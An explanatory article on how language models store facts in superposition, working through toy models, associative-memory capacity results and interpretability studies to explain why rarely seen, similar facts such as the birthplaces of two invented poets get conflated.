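# Interference between similar facts in neural networks, and why rarely seen facts are conflated

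## How a neural network represents facts, and what superposition means

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, answer many factual questions from memory. They learn these facts in training, while learning to predict the next word of a very large body of text, and the facts are stored in a shared set of numbers. Facts that share numbers can disrupt one another, which is called interference. This is one possible explanation for why a model may attribute details about one person to a similar but obscure person.

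Lieve Daems and Anneke Roelants are two invented Flemish poets of the 1920s. Both wrote in Dutch, taught school and published two thin collections. Daems was born in Aalst but taught in Kortrijk, where Roelants was born. The training text mentions each woman only a handful of times, so facts about them are rare compared with others. When a user asks where Daems was born, the model answers "Kortrijk". This error is a conflation, because it gives one subject an attribute that belongs to a similar one. Sharing representations between similar subjects can also be useful, since a model trained on only one mention of Daems may still correctly predict that she wrote in Dutch.

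Researchers often work with invented people too, because they can then control what the training text contains. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a population in which each person has a unique full name and six attributes, including a birthplace drawn from 800 cities and a university drawn from 200. Many of these people share a city or a university, and only the name identifies which of them a sentence is about.

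### Facts, vectors and directions

A fact links a subject (Daems), a relation (born in) and an answer (Aalst). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the same three parts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They test a model by giving it the subject and relation ("The Space Needle is located in the city of") and checking whether it supplies the answer.

A neural network contains weights and activations. Weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay the same for every input. Activations are numbers the network computes from a particular input. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a vector of d activations for each token. The number d, called the model's width, is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3.

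A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this person is a poet". No definition is fully satisfactory, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any. How features appear in the activations matters more for interference. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has a direction. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and feature 2 with strength x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. A later layer can read a feature by taking the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. The inner product of two directions is their overlap. For directions of length one, it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle, 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are opposite.

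The terms key and value come from work on how networks look up facts. A transformer, the design behind most language models, alternates attention layers, which carry information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes a feed-forward layer as f(x·Kᵀ)·V. The layer compares the incoming vector x with every row of K, and the strength of each match determines how much of the corresponding row of V goes into the output. Meng and colleagues use the terms slightly differently. Their key is the internal vector that represents the subject, their value is the vector of the answer to be retrieved, and they call a weight matrix that returns the value when given the key an associative memory.

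*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* traced where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, looks up facts. Its experiments added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, then restored one clean internal vector at a time. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, in a middle layer at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that effect came through the feed-forward layers.

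Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, argue for an alternative to the key-value picture, in which a subject's vector can itself contain the answers, as a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and the feed-forward layer selects the one that the question asks for. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 65,000 random facts (4,096 subjects with 16 relations each). A width of 128 was enough for perfect recall when the subject vectors were trained, but the model needed 512 when they were random and fixed. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find this solution and that it saves width, but it is much less clear how far large models depend on it.

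### How many directions fit

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all at right angles, but it can hold many more if the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, used simulations to spread 8,000 directions through 768 dimensions. The largest overlap between any two was 0.082, so every pair was within five degrees of perpendicular. In 32 dimensions, the best arrangement of 8,000 directions had a largest overlap of about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768.

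Mathematicians have long known that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, but the general theorems give weak lower bounds at these sizes. Luisto calculates that one standard result guarantees only 13 directions with overlaps below a third in 768 dimensions, even though 768 exactly perpendicular directions exist.

Small overlaps between features add up when many are active together, which can make the features hard to read back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that if at most k features are active at a time, a width proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and recover each with an inner product. The proof keeps every overlap below ε/k, so k active features can shift any readout by at most ε. Because the required width depends only on the logarithm of m, the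 number of stored features can grow exponentially with width, as long as few are active together.

That guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the small disturbances push the same way. On a typical input, some push up and others down, so much of the disturbance cancels. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a width proportional to k log m is enough in the typical case. Similar facts may see less of this cancellation, because their overlaps may well all point the same way. Both results show what well-placed directions can achieve, but they don't guarantee that training will place the directions for two Flemish poets well.

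Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) add the condition that some decoder must be able to recover each feature to a good approximation, which excludes directions that overlap too heavily to be separated.

Real language models seem to work this way. Their vocabularies commonly exceed fifty thousand tokens, far more than even GPT-3's width of 12,288. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output vectors for tokens in four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The average squared overlap between them fell roughly as one over the width, as it does for random directions. This is good evidence of superposition among tokens, but only indirect evidence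 about facts, which nobody can list and count in the same way.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. It receives n feature values, squeezes them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to reproduce the original values:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants, the biases. Written out for a single feature, the readout is

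x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ).

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with feature i. These overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, and if they were all zero, there would be no interference. More generally, interference is the effect that one stored feature or fact has on the readout of another because their directions overlap.

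The smallest case has two features and one dimension. One way to store both is to set W = [1, −1], which makes them point in opposite directions along the same line. The network then keeps only the difference h = x₁ − x₂, and with zero biases it returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Stored number h | Output (x₁′, x₂′) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
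| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the output is exactly right, because the overlap of −1 makes the other feature's readout negative and ReLU sets it to zero. When both are active at full strength, they cancel, and the network outputs zero for both. No decoder could fix this, because the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0) are stored as the same number.

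Whether superposition reduces the error depends on how often both features are active. In the toy model, each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Storing both as [1, −1] gives an expected squared error of p²/3, all of it from inputs with both active. Giving the first feature the whole dimension and always guessing the average for the second gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Superposition has about one nineteenth of the error of this alternative at p = 0.05 and four times as much at p = 1. The errors are equal at p = 4/7.

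Sparsity is the name for how seldom a feature is active across inputs, so a smaller p means a sparser feature. Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade in training. With 20 features and five dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the five most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more and more of them in superposition. Without ReLU this never pays. (Sparsity should not be confused with rarity: every feature in a data set can be equally sparse, while a fact is rare only in comparison with others.)

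A line has room for only two features, one in each direction. When five features share a plane, the trained network arranges them as a pentagon, so each direction has an overlap of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. The positive overlaps would make a feature appear slightly present when only its neighbour is, so training sets a small negative bias, which removes weak readings but also slightly reduces the true signal. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and the pentagons may well not. The readout formula, however, is simple algebra and holds wherever a network reads a sum of directions with an inner product.

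The amount of overlap only partly determines how much harm follows. Garg and colleagues point out that a network may write a feature along one direction and read it along another, in which case the overlap that matters is between one feature's reading direction and the other's writing direction. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose measuring interference as a product of the overlap, how often the two features are active together, and how strong they are when both are active. By that measure, the pair [1, −1] has very little interference at p = 0.05, even though its overlap is the largest possible.

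Their measure is zero for two features that are never active together, so it does not capture a kind of interference that matters for facts. An active feature can still disturb the readout of an absent one, as in the pentagon. No text mentions both Daems and Roelants, so the collision in the table's last row never occurs for them. But the key for Daems is close to the key for Roelants, so it can retrieve part of what the network stored for Roelants.

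### What "similar" can mean

Researchers say that similar things interfere, and they mean different things by it.

In this literature, "correlated" nearly always means active together, as with features or facts that the training text mentions together. Prieto and colleagues trained a version of the toy model on Wikipedia text, using the presence or absence of 10,000 common words as its features. "December" and "Christmas" received overlapping directions because they tend to occur in the same passages. The overlap was helpful because the presence of "December" moved the readout for "Christmas" toward the correct value. This is called constructive interference.

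Subjects can also be similar because they share attributes, as the two poets do. Ravfogel and colleagues' picture shows how this could produce overlap. Suppose a subject's vector is the sum of six attribute vectors of equal length, nearly perpendicular to one another. Two subjects that share four of the six then have vectors with a cosine of about 4/6, or 0.67, even if no sentence ever names them both. This is an extrapolation, because in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment no two subjects had the same answer to the same question. They did find, in five pretrained language models, that a linear map can often recover a person's attributes from the vector at the end of the name, so the attribute information this overlap requires is present in real models.

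Meng and colleagues take the key from the last token of the subject's name, so a shared surname could plausibly also place the keys for Lieve Daems and an unrelated cyclist called Jef Daems close together. Attention has already brought in information from the first name by that token, but how well this separates the two keys would have to be measured.

Two things are often similar in one of these ways but not the others. A poet and her publisher appear in the same sentences but may share hardly any attributes. Daems and Roelants share nearly every attribute but are not mentioned together, and the cyclist shares only a surname. We therefore can't assume that the results of an experiment on words that occur together also apply to obscure people who resemble each other.

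### Merging and conflation

Merging occurs when a network represents several facts or features mainly by what they share, with little or nothing to tell them apart. For example, it might represent both women with one vector for "minor Flemish poet of the 1920s". Merging would readily produce conflation in the model's answers, but a conflated answer does not prove that merging occurred. The model that answered "Kortrijk" may have merged the two poets, or it may equally have kept Daems distinct and retrieved the town where she taught instead of the town where she was born.

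Mistakes of the latter kind can be the most common. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained networks that were too narrow for their 65,000 facts and sorted the errors. Between 78 and 84 per cent were answers about the right subject for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. All relations in that experiment drew on the same pool of answers, and each answer was correct for exactly one subject per relation. Each of those errors was therefore the right answer for another subject under the relation being asked about, so someone who saw only the outputs could have mistaken it for a mix-up between two subjects. The correct answer usually still ranked high. In the widest of these networks, its median rank on the errors was third out of 4,096. The comparable check for Daems would be how highly the model ranked Aalst.

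## How similar facts leak into each other in a shared memory

A single weight matrix can act as an associative memory, and it is simple enough to show exactly how one stored fact disturbs another. Take a key k and a value v, each a vector of d numbers, with k of length one. The product vkᵀ is a d × d matrix, and multiplying it by k gives back v, because k·k = 1. To store many facts, the memory adds up one such matrix per fact:

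W = Σᵢ sᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

The number sᵢ is the strength of fact i in the memory. Presenting the key for fact B gives

W k_B = s_B v_B + Σᵢ≠B sᵢ (kᵢ·k_B) vᵢ.

The first term is the value we want. The sum contains the value of every other stored fact, weighted by that fact's strength and by the overlap between its key and B's key. The network then takes the inner product of the result with each candidate answer's vector and picks the candidate with the highest score. Only one key is present here, so all the interference comes from facts already stored in the weights.

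The idea is much older than language models. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, wrote down the same sum and split the readout the same way. Recall is perfect if all the keys are perpendicular. Otherwise, the other stored items produce crosstalk, which can have the same sign as the wanted data or the opposite sign. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, derived the sum from a model of neurons in which the connection between two cells changes in proportion to the product of their activities. The memory is "interactive" because the traces interact in storage. To calculate the noise, Anderson assumed that traces are uncorrelated and equally powerful. Neither assumption holds for a rare fact that resembles a common one, and Anderson admitted that equal power seemed unnatural because a trace's power loosely stands for its importance.

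Overlap between keys is also useful. Kohonen pointed out that an incomplete key can retrieve a stored item if it still correlates highly with the original key. A simulation with two stored patterns of 140 elements recovered most of each pattern from a fragment. The same property causes errors when two subjects are alike, because the matrix processes an intact key for Daems in the same way as a damaged copy of Roelants's key.

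### Two facts, one of them rare

Suppose, for illustration, that the memory holds only fact A, with strength 1, and the rarer fact B, with strength 0.3. Their answers are perpendicular.

| Key presented | Overlap of the two keys | Score of A's answer | Score of B's answer | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A's (wrong) |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | B's (right) |
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.24 | A's (right) |
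| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 | A's (right) |

B is recalled correctly if its strength exceeds A's strength times the overlap between their keys. If A has a strength of 1, B needs a strength above 0.8 when the overlap is 0.8, but only above 0.1 when the overlap is 0.1. The same rule holds when the answers aren't perpendicular. If they overlap by c, the gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − c, which shrinks it but keeps its sign. A negative overlap between the keys doesn't harm B, because it lowers the score of A's answer.

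The damage is one-sided. A's key also picks up some of B's answer, but A can never lose to a weaker fact, because the overlap of two different keys is below 1. For the same reason, two facts of equal strength can't displace each other on their own, however similar their keys are. (How frequency and the choice of optimiser determine a fact's strength is a matter for the next section.)

Daems and Roelants are both obscure, so under the rule the model should get both birthplaces right if the memory holds nothing else. But a real memory also holds other facts about them, and leaks can add up. Suppose the key stands for a subject and relation together, so that "Daems, born in" overlaps by 0.6 with both "Roelants, born in" and "Daems, taught in". The answer to both of those is Kortrijk. If all three facts have strength 0.3, Kortrijk scores 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36, while the correct answer, Aalst, scores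 0.3. The memory returns the wrong town, though neither leak alone would have caused the error. Addition helps when the question is which language Daems wrote in, because every similar poet who wrote in Dutch adds to the right answer.

### How much a memory holds when its keys are random

The overlaps between random keys are small and can be positive or negative, so most of the leakage cancels. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the plain sum can then store a number of facts proportional to d², the number of weights in the matrix, apart from logarithmic factors. With perpendicular keys it could store only d facts. They also trained matrices of different sizes and found that the number of associations each could hold at 99 per cent accuracy grew as predicted.

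Two years later, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved the exact limit in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. For large memories with random keys and answers, some matrix ranks the right answer first for all n facts if d² is above 2n log n, and no matrix does if d² is below it. Roughly, the argument is that the right answer scores about 1, while each wrong answer receives small leaks from all the stored facts, which add up to a random score of typical size √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times the typical one, so the right answer comes first when √(2n log n)/d is below 1, or equivalently when d² is above 2n log n.

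For a width of 768, this is about 29,000 facts, compared with 768 for perpendicular keys. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently reached the same threshold in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. The networks they trained stored more facts than the formula predicts, because the formula is exact only in the limit of very large memories.

The plain sum falls well short of this. Barnfield and colleagues could guarantee perfect recall for it only when d² is above 8n log n, which allows about 8,200 facts at the same width. Beyond that point, it still recalls most facts correctly, but a few keys fail. In their proof, they fix this by reserving a small share of the dimensions to store a second copy of only the facts that fail or barely succeed.

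Giorlandino and colleagues studied how an optimal matrix stores more facts than the plain sum. In the plain sum, the scores of the right answers fluctuate widely. The optimal matrix raises each right answer's score just above the highest score a wrong one is likely to reach. Facts in a nearly full memory would then have thin margins, so a small change to a key might flip an answer. This is an inference that their experiments did not test.

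An overfull memory can still rank the right answer near the top, even if not first. Barnfield and colleagues also calculated when this happens. By their formula, a matrix of width 768 could keep the right answer among the top one per cent of candidates for nearly all of about 73,000 facts. This agrees with the results of Ravfogel and colleagues, whose narrow networks usually ranked the right answer high even when they got the question wrong.

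All these results assume that every fact has its own answer. Nichani and colleagues warn that capacity may fall to about d when many keys share an answer. In the plain sum, this happens because each key adds its overlap to its answer's score at full weight. If n facts are spread evenly over M answers, about n/M keys contribute to each score. With random keys, their overlaps total about √(n/(Md)), so n has to stay below roughly Md. For birthplaces drawn from 800 cities, this hardly matters at a width of 768. For a relation with 20 possible answers, such as a poet's language, the limit at that width is about 15,000 facts, whereas d² is about 590,000.

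### When the keys resemble one another

Real subjects don't have random keys. Suppose all the keys share a common component, perhaps because they all stand for people, and every pair overlaps by about 0.3. The noise in a wrong answer's score then grows from √n/d to 0.3√(n/d), which is about eight times as much at a width of 768. Because noise grows with the square root of n, the plain sum can store only about one seventieth as many facts as it could with random keys.

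Kropff and Treves (2007), in *Uninformative memories will prevail*, studied this problem in a model of memory in the brain. Their network is autoassociative, meaning it stores patterns of activity across its neurons and completes a pattern when given part of it. The standard learning rule subtracts the same average activity from every neuron before multiplying activities together. The number of patterns the network could store grew in proportion to the connections per neuron when the patterns were uncorrelated, but stopped growing when they were correlated, and in very large networks fell towards zero.

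This happens because some neurons are active in many patterns. Subtracting the overall average from such a neuron's activity leaves a remainder that tends to have the same sign across patterns, so the remainders add up in proportion to the number of patterns. Kropff and Treves subtracted each neuron's own average instead, and capacity again grew in proportion to the number of connections. The equivalent in the matrix memory is to subtract the average key from every key before storing it.

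After this repair, the memories were no longer equally robust. When Kropff and Treves removed connections step by step in a simulated network of 500 neurons and 50 patterns, the network lost some patterns much earlier than others. Their theory predicts that patterns survive best when they rely on neurons that few other patterns use. A pattern made up largely of neurons that many patterns share has less left after the subtraction to support its recall. This doesn't establish that language models behave the same way, but the arithmetic would apply to any subject whose key consists mostly of features it shares with others.

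Subtracting the average removes only what all the keys share, but Daems and Roelants share much more with each other than with people in general. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model makes concepts interfere because they are related. In one of its examples, features for the objects in a hand game interfere with one another, and so do features for a coin, but the two groups are perpendicular, so they don't interfere with each other. Keys in a real model probably form many such clusters, at different scales.

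Correlation between keys does not always lower the capacity. Giorlandino and colleagues note that if all the keys come from one stretched cloud of random points, the best matrix can undo the stretching, so the capacity is the same as for an even cloud. The plain sum can't undo the stretching. Their result also doesn't cover keys that lie much closer together than random draws from such a cloud would, such as those for a cluster of Flemish poets.

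### What error correction can repair

The plain sum adds each fact to the matrix without checking what the matrix returns for it. Nichani and colleagues show that one step of gradient descent produces exactly this sum under a simple loss that rewards matching each key to its value. Training normally continues for many more steps, which adjust the matrix based on the remaining errors.

With enough correction, a linear memory can eliminate the leaks. *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators* (Kohonen and Ruohonen, 1973) proved that a matrix can return every stored value exactly, without crosstalk, as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. This is a mild requirement if there are no more keys than dimensions. If the keys are not independent, the same formula gives the matrix with the smallest total squared error.

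In the two-fact example, B's key can be written as k_B = 0.8k_A + 0.6e, where e is a direction of length one at right angles to A's key. Any linear memory then satisfies

W k_B = 0.8 W k_A + 0.6 W e.

If the memory answers A correctly, B's key always brings in 0.8 of A's answer, whatever the training method. Training can then adjust only We, the memory's output for e, the direction that distinguishes B's key from A's. For the memory to return B's answer exactly, We must equal (v_B − 0.8v_A)/0.6, which combines B's answer with a correction that cancels A's contribution. The whole correction therefore has to be stored along e.

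This makes the memory more sensitive to errors in the key. An error along e changes the score of B's answer by 1.7 times the size of the error, and by about seven times when the overlap is 0.99. The additive picture therefore works well for a memory early in training, or for facts that later training barely touches, but poorly for facts that training has corrected many times. Whether a rare fact gets enough correction depends partly on how fast a network learns the parts that similar facts share and the parts that distinguish them, which a later section covers.

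A language model only has to rank the right answer first, which is a looser standard than exact recall. When the answers are arbitrary, a matrix can return at most d independent values exactly, but it can rank the right answer first for far more facts.

### What a nonlinearity adds

The feed-forward layers of a transformer apply a nonlinear function between two matrices, and this can weaken the leaks. Nichani and colleagues constructed such a layer whose output is approximately

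F(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·x)ᵖ,

so that each stored value arrives in proportion to the overlap raised to the power p. B now survives if its strength exceeds A's strength times the overlap to the power p. With p = 6, an overlap of 0.8 counts as only 0.26, and the rare fact from the table is safe at a strength of 0.3. High powers are expensive, however. In this construction p is about log m/log d for a layer with m neurons, so p = 6 would take about d⁶ neurons. A layer four times as wide as its input, at a width of 768, reaches only about 1.2. The construction is a device for a proof, and trained layers may find better ways to use their neurons.

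Names are a good test of interference because many people share a first name or surname. In 2026, two researchers built a small network by hand that recognises the names of eight famous athletes. Its input marks which first name and surname are present, and its output should be positive only for a real pair, such as Babe Ruth or Peyton Manning.

The network has six neurons, each with a list of four athletes. A neuron adds 1 if the first name is on its list and 1 if the surname is, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero, so it outputs 1 if both names are on its list and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these outputs and subtracts 2.5 to get a score. Each athlete is on three lists, so Peyton Manning scores 0.5. The invented Peyton Ruth scores −0.5, because Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth appear together on two lists. Babe Jordan activates no neurons and scores −2.5. The number of neurons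 needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, so 12 neurons are enough for 64.

The name Peyton Ruth illustrates interference in this design. It combines the names of two known people, so it collects part of the evidence for each and falls one vote short of acceptance. The threshold prevents the error, but a modest disturbance would be more likely to cause a mistake for Peyton Ruth than for Babe Jordan.

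The researchers then trained a network of the same size, and it used this method only in part. Some of its neurons added evidence for valid names, as the method intended. Others worked in opposing pairs and added evidence against invalid names. For these pairs, each first name gets a number and its surname gets the opposite number, so Babe is +1 and Ruth is −1, while Peyton is +2 and Manning is −2. A real name sums to zero. Peyton Ruth sums to 1, and any nonzero sum makes one neuron of the pair fire, which counts against the name.

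Two neurons are enough to memorise any number of pairs in this way, provided that no first name or surname occurs in more than one pair. The method fails when names are shared. If Lieve Daems, Jef Daems and Jef Peeters are all real people, the numbers for Lieve Peeters must also sum to zero, so the network accepts someone who does not exist. The result also doesn't identify the person, so it could not be used to look up a birthplace. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that a trained network may combine superposition with quite different methods, even when its designers expect only one mechanism.

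### The attempt to trace facts about athletes

The most detailed attempt to follow this process in a real language model gave largely negative results. In a 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

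For athletes with two-token names, five feed-forward layers can replace the relevant part of the model. These layers receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and a linear readout gives the athlete's sport. This reduced model was right for 86 per cent of the names in a filtered set.

When a full name is represented as the sum of two name vectors, a single neuron can have trouble distinguishing it from other combinations of the same names. Suppose a neuron detects basketball players by firing when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If it fires for Michael Jordan and for Tim Duncan, it must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the two invented names contain the same four parts. The layers have to break up this additive structure before they can treat each full name as a separate subject.

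One hypothesis was that single neurons do this in one step, much like the voting neurons in the hand-built network. Each neuron would detect several full names and output everything the model knows about those people. Three tests went against it:

- Cutting the connections between the five layers clearly damaged recall, so later layers depend on intermediate results from earlier ones.
- The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
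- For the typical neuron with a direct effect on the answer, its own nonlinearity accounted for only about 23 per cent of its response to the combination of names. Earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

The other hypothesis, also false in its pure form, was that early layers scramble each full name into a nearly random vector, almost perpendicular to those of other names, and that later layers look up the sport. This would turn similar keys into nearly random ones, like those in the capacity theorems. But a simple linear classifier could predict the sport from the early layers better than chance, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. These layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which would not happen if they scrambled all names in the same way.

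A weaker version may still be right. The team added the vectors for pairs such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then did the same for the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the layers only added up first name and surname, the two sums would be equal. By the team's measure, the outputs of most layers were 60 to 70 per cent of the way to having no such additive structure. The running total that the model passes from layer to layer rose from about 30 per cent after the first of the five layers to about 50 per cent after the last. This suggests that the layers that recognise names remove much, but not all, of the similarity that a shared surname creates between people such as Lieve Daems and Jef Daems. The team measured well-known athletes, and a model may separate obscure people less well.

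The team found one neuron with a fairly clear role. It distinguished baseball players from the others with an area under the curve of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to unrelated text, including the word "External" in "External Links". After six or seven months of full-time work in total, the researchers essentially gave up on explaining the lookup neuron by neuron, and suggested that others treat these layers as a black box that turns names into useful vectors.

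Facts may still interfere with each other even though the search found no neat mechanism. A lookup table has little internal structure to discover, and 1,500 facts were too few to constrain the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers. But the search did fail, so nobody has used this approach to trace a conflation in a large model to the overlap of two particular stored facts.

### Interference weights

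Even someone who could identify every feature in a model would still have to work out which connections between the features the model actually uses. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights between those features must share space as well. Some of the resulting connections are useful, while others, called interference weights, appear only because the features' directions overlap.

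The toy model from the previous section contains interference weights, which are the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW. The diagonal entries are the useful weights, which connect each feature to itself. Olah and colleagues trained a version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random start. The useful weights were large and positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

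In that model, a weight's size alone is a good indication of whether it is useful, but not when the connections are more varied. Olah and colleagues trained another network to imitate connections of different strengths among 128 features, using only 16 dimensions. Weak useful connections and strong interference weights had similar sizes, so no cut-off could separate them. Earlier work on a one-layer language model had found the same pattern in a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text.

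Size alone isn't enough to sort the weights properly. One definition is based on how each weight differs from the value it would have if the model had enough dimensions to avoid superposition. Another is based on whether removing the weight makes the model worse. Both are feasible in a toy model but take far more computation in a large one, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, reaching 100 trillion for ten million features. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation, such as how often a weight has an effect and how large that effect is on average. These looked more promising for finding the most important connections than for finding all of them. They describe the whole note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

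*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) made some progress on the toy problem by learning which weights to keep. Its method separated useful weights from interference more cleanly than the alternatives tested, and deleting the lowest-ranked weights reduced the loss below that of the complete network. This supports the idea that many interference weights are harmful, at least in a network with 128 features.

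A stored fact about a person can look identical to a leak. A connection from "this is Lieve Daems" to "Kortrijk" might record where she taught, or it might be a by-product of storing where Roelants was born. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that split a trained model's weights into separate components. Researchers might eventually be able to use such methods to tell a stored fact from a leak.

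## Why rarely seen facts get less room

In the two-fact example, the rarer fact had an assumed strength of 0.3. In a trained network, strength depends on how often a fact appears, because frequency affects both which arrangement of directions gives the lowest error and how fast training strengthens each fact. Longer training might help if a rare fact is weak because training strengthens it slowly, but it won't help if the fact is weak because the best arrangement leaves little room for it.

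### Unequal features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested when their toy network stores a feature. They gave it one dimension for two features, then varied how sparse both features were and how important the second was. Importance is a factor that multiplies a feature's error in the training loss. The network either ignored the second feature, stored the two in opposite directions along the one dimension, or stored only the second. It switched abruptly between these outcomes, so a map of them resembles a phase diagram of water.

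In the earlier toy example, whether sharing the line gives the lowest loss depends on how often the features are active and how important they are. If each feature is active with probability p and the extra one has importance I relative to the first, sharing the line gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, while ignoring the extra feature gives I(p/3 − p²/4). At p = 0.05, sharing is best for any I between about 0.03 and 37. At p = 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.67 and 1.5. Above p = 4/7, sharing is never best, and the loss is lowest when the line represents only the more important feature.

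That experiment made both features rarer together. Elhage and colleagues also varied the frequency of a single feature in the pentagon, where five features share a plane and each starts out active 5 per cent of the time. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, its neighbours moved closer and it took up less space. Below a certain frequency, the rare feature's vector shrank to zero and the other four formed two pairs of opposites.

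Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share of the space by its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, one in an opposite pair scores 1/2, one at a corner of a regular pentagon scores 2/5, and a dropped feature scores 0. When the pentagon collapses, each of the four remaining features goes from 2/5 to 1/2, and the total stays at two dimensions.

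The collapse happens when a feature becomes rare enough that dropping it gives a lower average loss than keeping it. Dropping a feature causes an error each time it appears, so the average loss from dropping it falls as it becomes rarer. Keeping it in the pentagon forces the four common features to overlap with their neighbours, which causes errors whether or not the rare feature is present.

But rarity alone doesn't cause a feature to be dropped. Suppose two equally important features share a line and are active with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The same arithmetic shows that storing both is better than dropping the second whenever p₁ is below 1 − 3p₂/4. However small p₂ becomes, the rare feature is still stored unless the common one is active almost all the time. When only the rare feature is active, the common feature's reading is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. The pentagon has no position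 where a fifth feature avoids interference in this way.

Rarity and sparsity therefore have opposite effects. If every feature becomes sparser, the network can store more of them, each in less space, whereas a single feature that becomes rarer than the rest loses space to them. Both occur in a language model's training text, since any one passage mentions very few people and some people appear far more often than others.

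Liu and colleagues gave the toy model 1,000 features, whose frequency fell as a power of their rank, and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. With strong decay, each feature's vector ended up with a length near 0 or near 1, and frequent features were more likely to be represented. When they reversed the decay so that it pushed every length towards 1, the network represented nearly all the features, but frequent ones still tended to have longer vectors. In a network with m dimensions, about m²/2 vectors were longer than 1, and these were spread out more evenly than random directions would be, unlike the vectors of rarer features.

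### Examples seen only once

The extreme case of a rarely seen fact is one that appears only once in the training text. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the toy model on a fixed set of T examples instead of an endless supply of new ones. Each example combined about ten active features out of 10,000, and the network had only two dimensions.

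With few examples, the directions of the features had no clear pattern, but the examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon. The network had stored each example as if it were a feature, so each of the T examples took up 2/T of a dimension. With 5,000 or more examples, it instead stored five of the real features as a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995. Between these two cases, its error on new examples rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

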